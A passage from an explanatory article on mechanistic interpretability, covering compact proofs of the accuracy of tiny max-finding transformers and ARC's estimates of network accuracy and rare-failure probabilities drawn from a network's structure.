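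Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 one-layer transformers that output the largest number in a list of four, each between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP. The head copies the numbers it attends to, and it gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it. On average, the transformers are right on 99.92% of lists. The table shows some of the 102 kinds of proof they compared.

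| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million lists | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simpler lists, with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also set separate limits on different parts of the calculation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the direct path from the last number to the output | 2 million | 63.3% |
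| The same, with a cruder limit on the approximation error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof works because a transformer of this kind must be right on a list if it is right on all the simpler related lists. The shorter proofs use more of the explanation and usually give weaker guarantees. The last two rows use the same approximation of a path that hardly affects the output, so the guarantee drops to almost zero entirely because of the cruder error limit. A low guarantee is therefore not evidence that a model performs badly.

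The guarantee can also indicate how faithful an explanation is. Some proofs assume that attention scores vary along a single direction, which is nearly true of these transformers. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be higher for transformers that fit this assumption more closely.

Unstructured noise is the main obstacle to short proofs. The attention scores depend on a product of several matrices. Reducing each matrix to its main direction leaves only small errors, but unless a proof includes how these errors combine, its bound has to cover the case where they all reinforce one another. For 10,000 independent errors of size 1, a typical total is about 100, but the worst case is 10,000. In the transformers, the worst-case bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that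 there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation. The accuracy guarantees for the permutation networks were also compact proofs. But these models are still tiny, and Gross and colleagues left larger ones to future work. A proof also covers only the specified inputs and definition of success. These are easy to specify for finding the largest of four numbers but much harder for behaving safely in a conversation.

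### Estimating accuracy from the mechanism

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asks for an accurate estimate instead of a guarantee. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, explaining a network means estimating its loss or accuracy from its structure, without relying on a sample of its answers. The explanation has to account for the network's errors as well as its successes, or the estimated accuracy will be too high.

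ARC studied three recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For each, the analysis led to a hand-built network that does the task better than the trained one.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Trained network | Network built by hand | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | about 0 |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | +1.5 points |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | +3.7 points |

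With two numbers, *x* and *y*, the smallest network's answer depends on whether *ax* − *by* is positive or negative. The positive coefficients *a* and *b* take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four of these regions, the sign is always right. In the other two, *a* and *b* would have to be equal for perfect accuracy, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. The boundary between the two answers is therefore slightly tilted away from the line *x* = *y*, and the network gets the pairs between the two lines wrong. For normally distributed inputs, these pairs make up about

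1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000,

which is very close to the measured error rate. The statement "it compares the two numbers" would have predicted no errors at all. Estimating the rate this precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

The 432-parameter network is much harder to explain. Some of its neurons approximately track the largest number seen so far, and others track the largest number when one position is left out. In the sequence 3, 9, 7, the maximum stays 9 if the 3 or the 7 is left out, but leaving out the 9 gives 7, the second-largest number. ARC found such patterns in five of the 16 neurons. The hand-built network extends the idea to all ten positions, using 22 neurons. Someone who took it as an explanation of the trained network would overstate the trained network's accuracy by 3.7 points.

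ARC doesn't make this mistake. It considers its explanation incomplete, partly because the approximations ignore errors that grow as the neurons become more complex. It has posed an open challenge to estimate this network's accuracy from its structure, matching the performance of random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC says that success would be a major breakthrough.

ARC has already beaten sampling on a larger scale for untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of randomly weighted networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any input. In some cases, it matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. But training creates patterns that the method doesn't track,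 so it doesn't yet work on trained networks.

Estimates of this kind would be most useful for failures that are too rare to find by testing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an event that requires three independent conditions, each holding for roughly one input in a million. Estimating the event's probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, but estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes only about 3 million. Unlike a proof, such an estimate can give false assurance if the explanation behind it is oversimplified. If the three conditions always occurred together, the event would happen about once in a million inputs, a trillion times as often as estimated.
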